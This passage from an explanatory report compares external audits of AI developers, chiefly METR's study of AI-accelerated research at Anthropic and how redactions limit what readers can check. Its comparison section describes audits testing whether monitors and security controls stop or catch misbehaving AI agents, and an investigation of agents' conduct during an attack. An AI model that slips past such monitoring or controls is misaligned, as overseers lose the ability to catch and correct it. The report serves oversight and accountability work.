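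Survey answers were much weaker evidence. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these estimates little weight because respondents had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, if half of a project consists of waiting for experiments to finish, doing the other half 12 times as fast would make the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast.

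The claim about causes is harder to support than the claim about speed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But this does not show that AI caused it, since a company can also speed up by hiring better researchers or finding better methods. METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025.

METR also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months. It had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times as it received more detailed information, and said it was not confident in this conclusion.

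NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that members of METR's team disagreed about some of the results. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This counts slightly in the study's favour, because auditors who change their minds are less likely to have chosen evidence to fit what they already believed.

#### Anthropic's own assessment

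In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the actual speed-up could plausibly exceed two.

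| Estimate | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public report, August | Effect of AI on the speed of research | Less than 2 |
| Anthropic, private report, August | The same | Just below 2 |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | Rise in the benchmark index, compared with earlier | 1.7 |
| METR, November | The same index, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
| METR, November | Overall rate of improvement, compared with earlier | About 2, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

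These figures conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's August estimates compare its research with what it would be without AI, while METR's headline figure compares progress now with progress in the past, whatever the cause. If the overall rate has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate, which is still below two. METR's figure also describes October, while Anthropic's risk report covers the models it had in mid-July.

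The two sides disagreed more clearly about how Anthropic presented its estimate. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's criticism seems fair, because an accurate statement can still hide how close a company is to a threshold.

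This matters because the threshold is meant to give early warning. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. METR's Cotra, who was reading her colleagues' work, went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. Anthropic promised to publish its own analysis within weeks, including its position under its safety policy.

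#### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders can roughly reproduce the benchmark trend for public models but not for unreleased models, whose scores helped raise the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

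The claims about causes and future progress are even harder to check. Readers cannot see how much each change in research methods contributed or what might slow the company down next year, because the redacted material includes METR's analysis of possible obstacles. They also cannot recalculate the 80 per cent figure under different assumptions.

Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is a plausible reason for the redactions. But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and its reputation and commercial prospects depended partly on how outsiders interpreted its progress. It is unclear whether this gave the company more reason to make its progress look faster or slower, because rapid progress might attract investors but also alarm regulators. Readers cannot tell from the public text whether the missing evidence would make the acceleration look larger or smaller.

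METR could at least say that Anthropic had used its redaction right and whether the findings depended on the missing material. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore give more weight to the speed estimate, which has some public support, than to the forecast, which has very little. An independent specialist could reduce the remaining uncertainty by reading the roughly 100-page private report and publishing a short statement on whether its evidence supports METR's conclusions.

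### The four audits compared

| Question | Anthropic's monitoring | Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's monitoring | Anthropic's research speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | Whether some monitors and security controls would stop a misbehaving agent | What the agents did and how they reasoned | Whether monitors would catch misbehaving agents | How much faster models are improving, and how much of this AI explains |
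| Access | Substantial access to selected systems; help from staff | About 1,300 transcripts and nine researchers, but not the main model | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Internal scores and research data; about 15 interviews |
| Reviewers | One, from METR | Three, from METR and Redwood | Two, from METR and Redwood | A team from METR |
| Criteria | The attacker's judgement and two small tests | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI | The researchers' stress tests | Anthropic's benchmark index and METR's judgement |
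| Timing | March 2026, with the system in use | From about two weeks after the attack | During an expansion of the system | August to October 2026, after Anthropic's own report |
| Frequency | One visit, with a tentative plan for another | One investigation, with three visits | One pilot | One study, alongside METR's second review of the topic that year |
| Control of the text | Redaction statement in the full report | OpenAI could redact; METR could disclose this | OpenAI could redact; the auditors could not disclose what | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose this |
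| Not examined | Other systems; METR describes no retest | Training, safeguards and planned fixes | Later changes; whether the fixes worked | Some data Anthropic considered too sensitive |

The most common weakness is that nobody outside the company confirmed the repairs. The first three audits all concerned failures of control, but their public reports give no independent evidence that the developer fixed any of those failures. A reader therefore can't assume that a company is safer because it was audited, even if the audit was excellent.

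The developer's limits on scope can also exclude closely related problems. In the Hugging Face investigation, the dates OpenAI set left out similar behaviour before and after the attack. A reader should look for what happened just outside the period or systems under review, since the developer's own statements sometimes reveal it, as OpenAI's conference presentation did with the earlier message boards.

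The public reports omit much of the evidence in the private ones. Some of these cuts protected real secrets, so the amount of missing evidence is not a good measure of an audit's quality. A better measure is whether the auditors can say which conclusions depend on the missing evidence. By that measure, the study of Anthropic's research is better than the review of OpenAI's monitoring, even though Anthropic removed most of the best evidence.

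Team size was a less reliable sign. Rein worked alone, yet the public learned more about his findings than about those of the two researchers at OpenAI, because METR could publish his in detail. One person was enough to show that Anthropic's monitoring had flaws, but not to estimate how many remained.

METR took part in all four audits, so they are not independent opinions. Other organisations joined under the agreements that followed in October and November, but mostly took on different tasks. A second opinion would be most valuable on the causes of Anthropic's acceleration, because METR's judgement matters most there and is hardest for readers to check.
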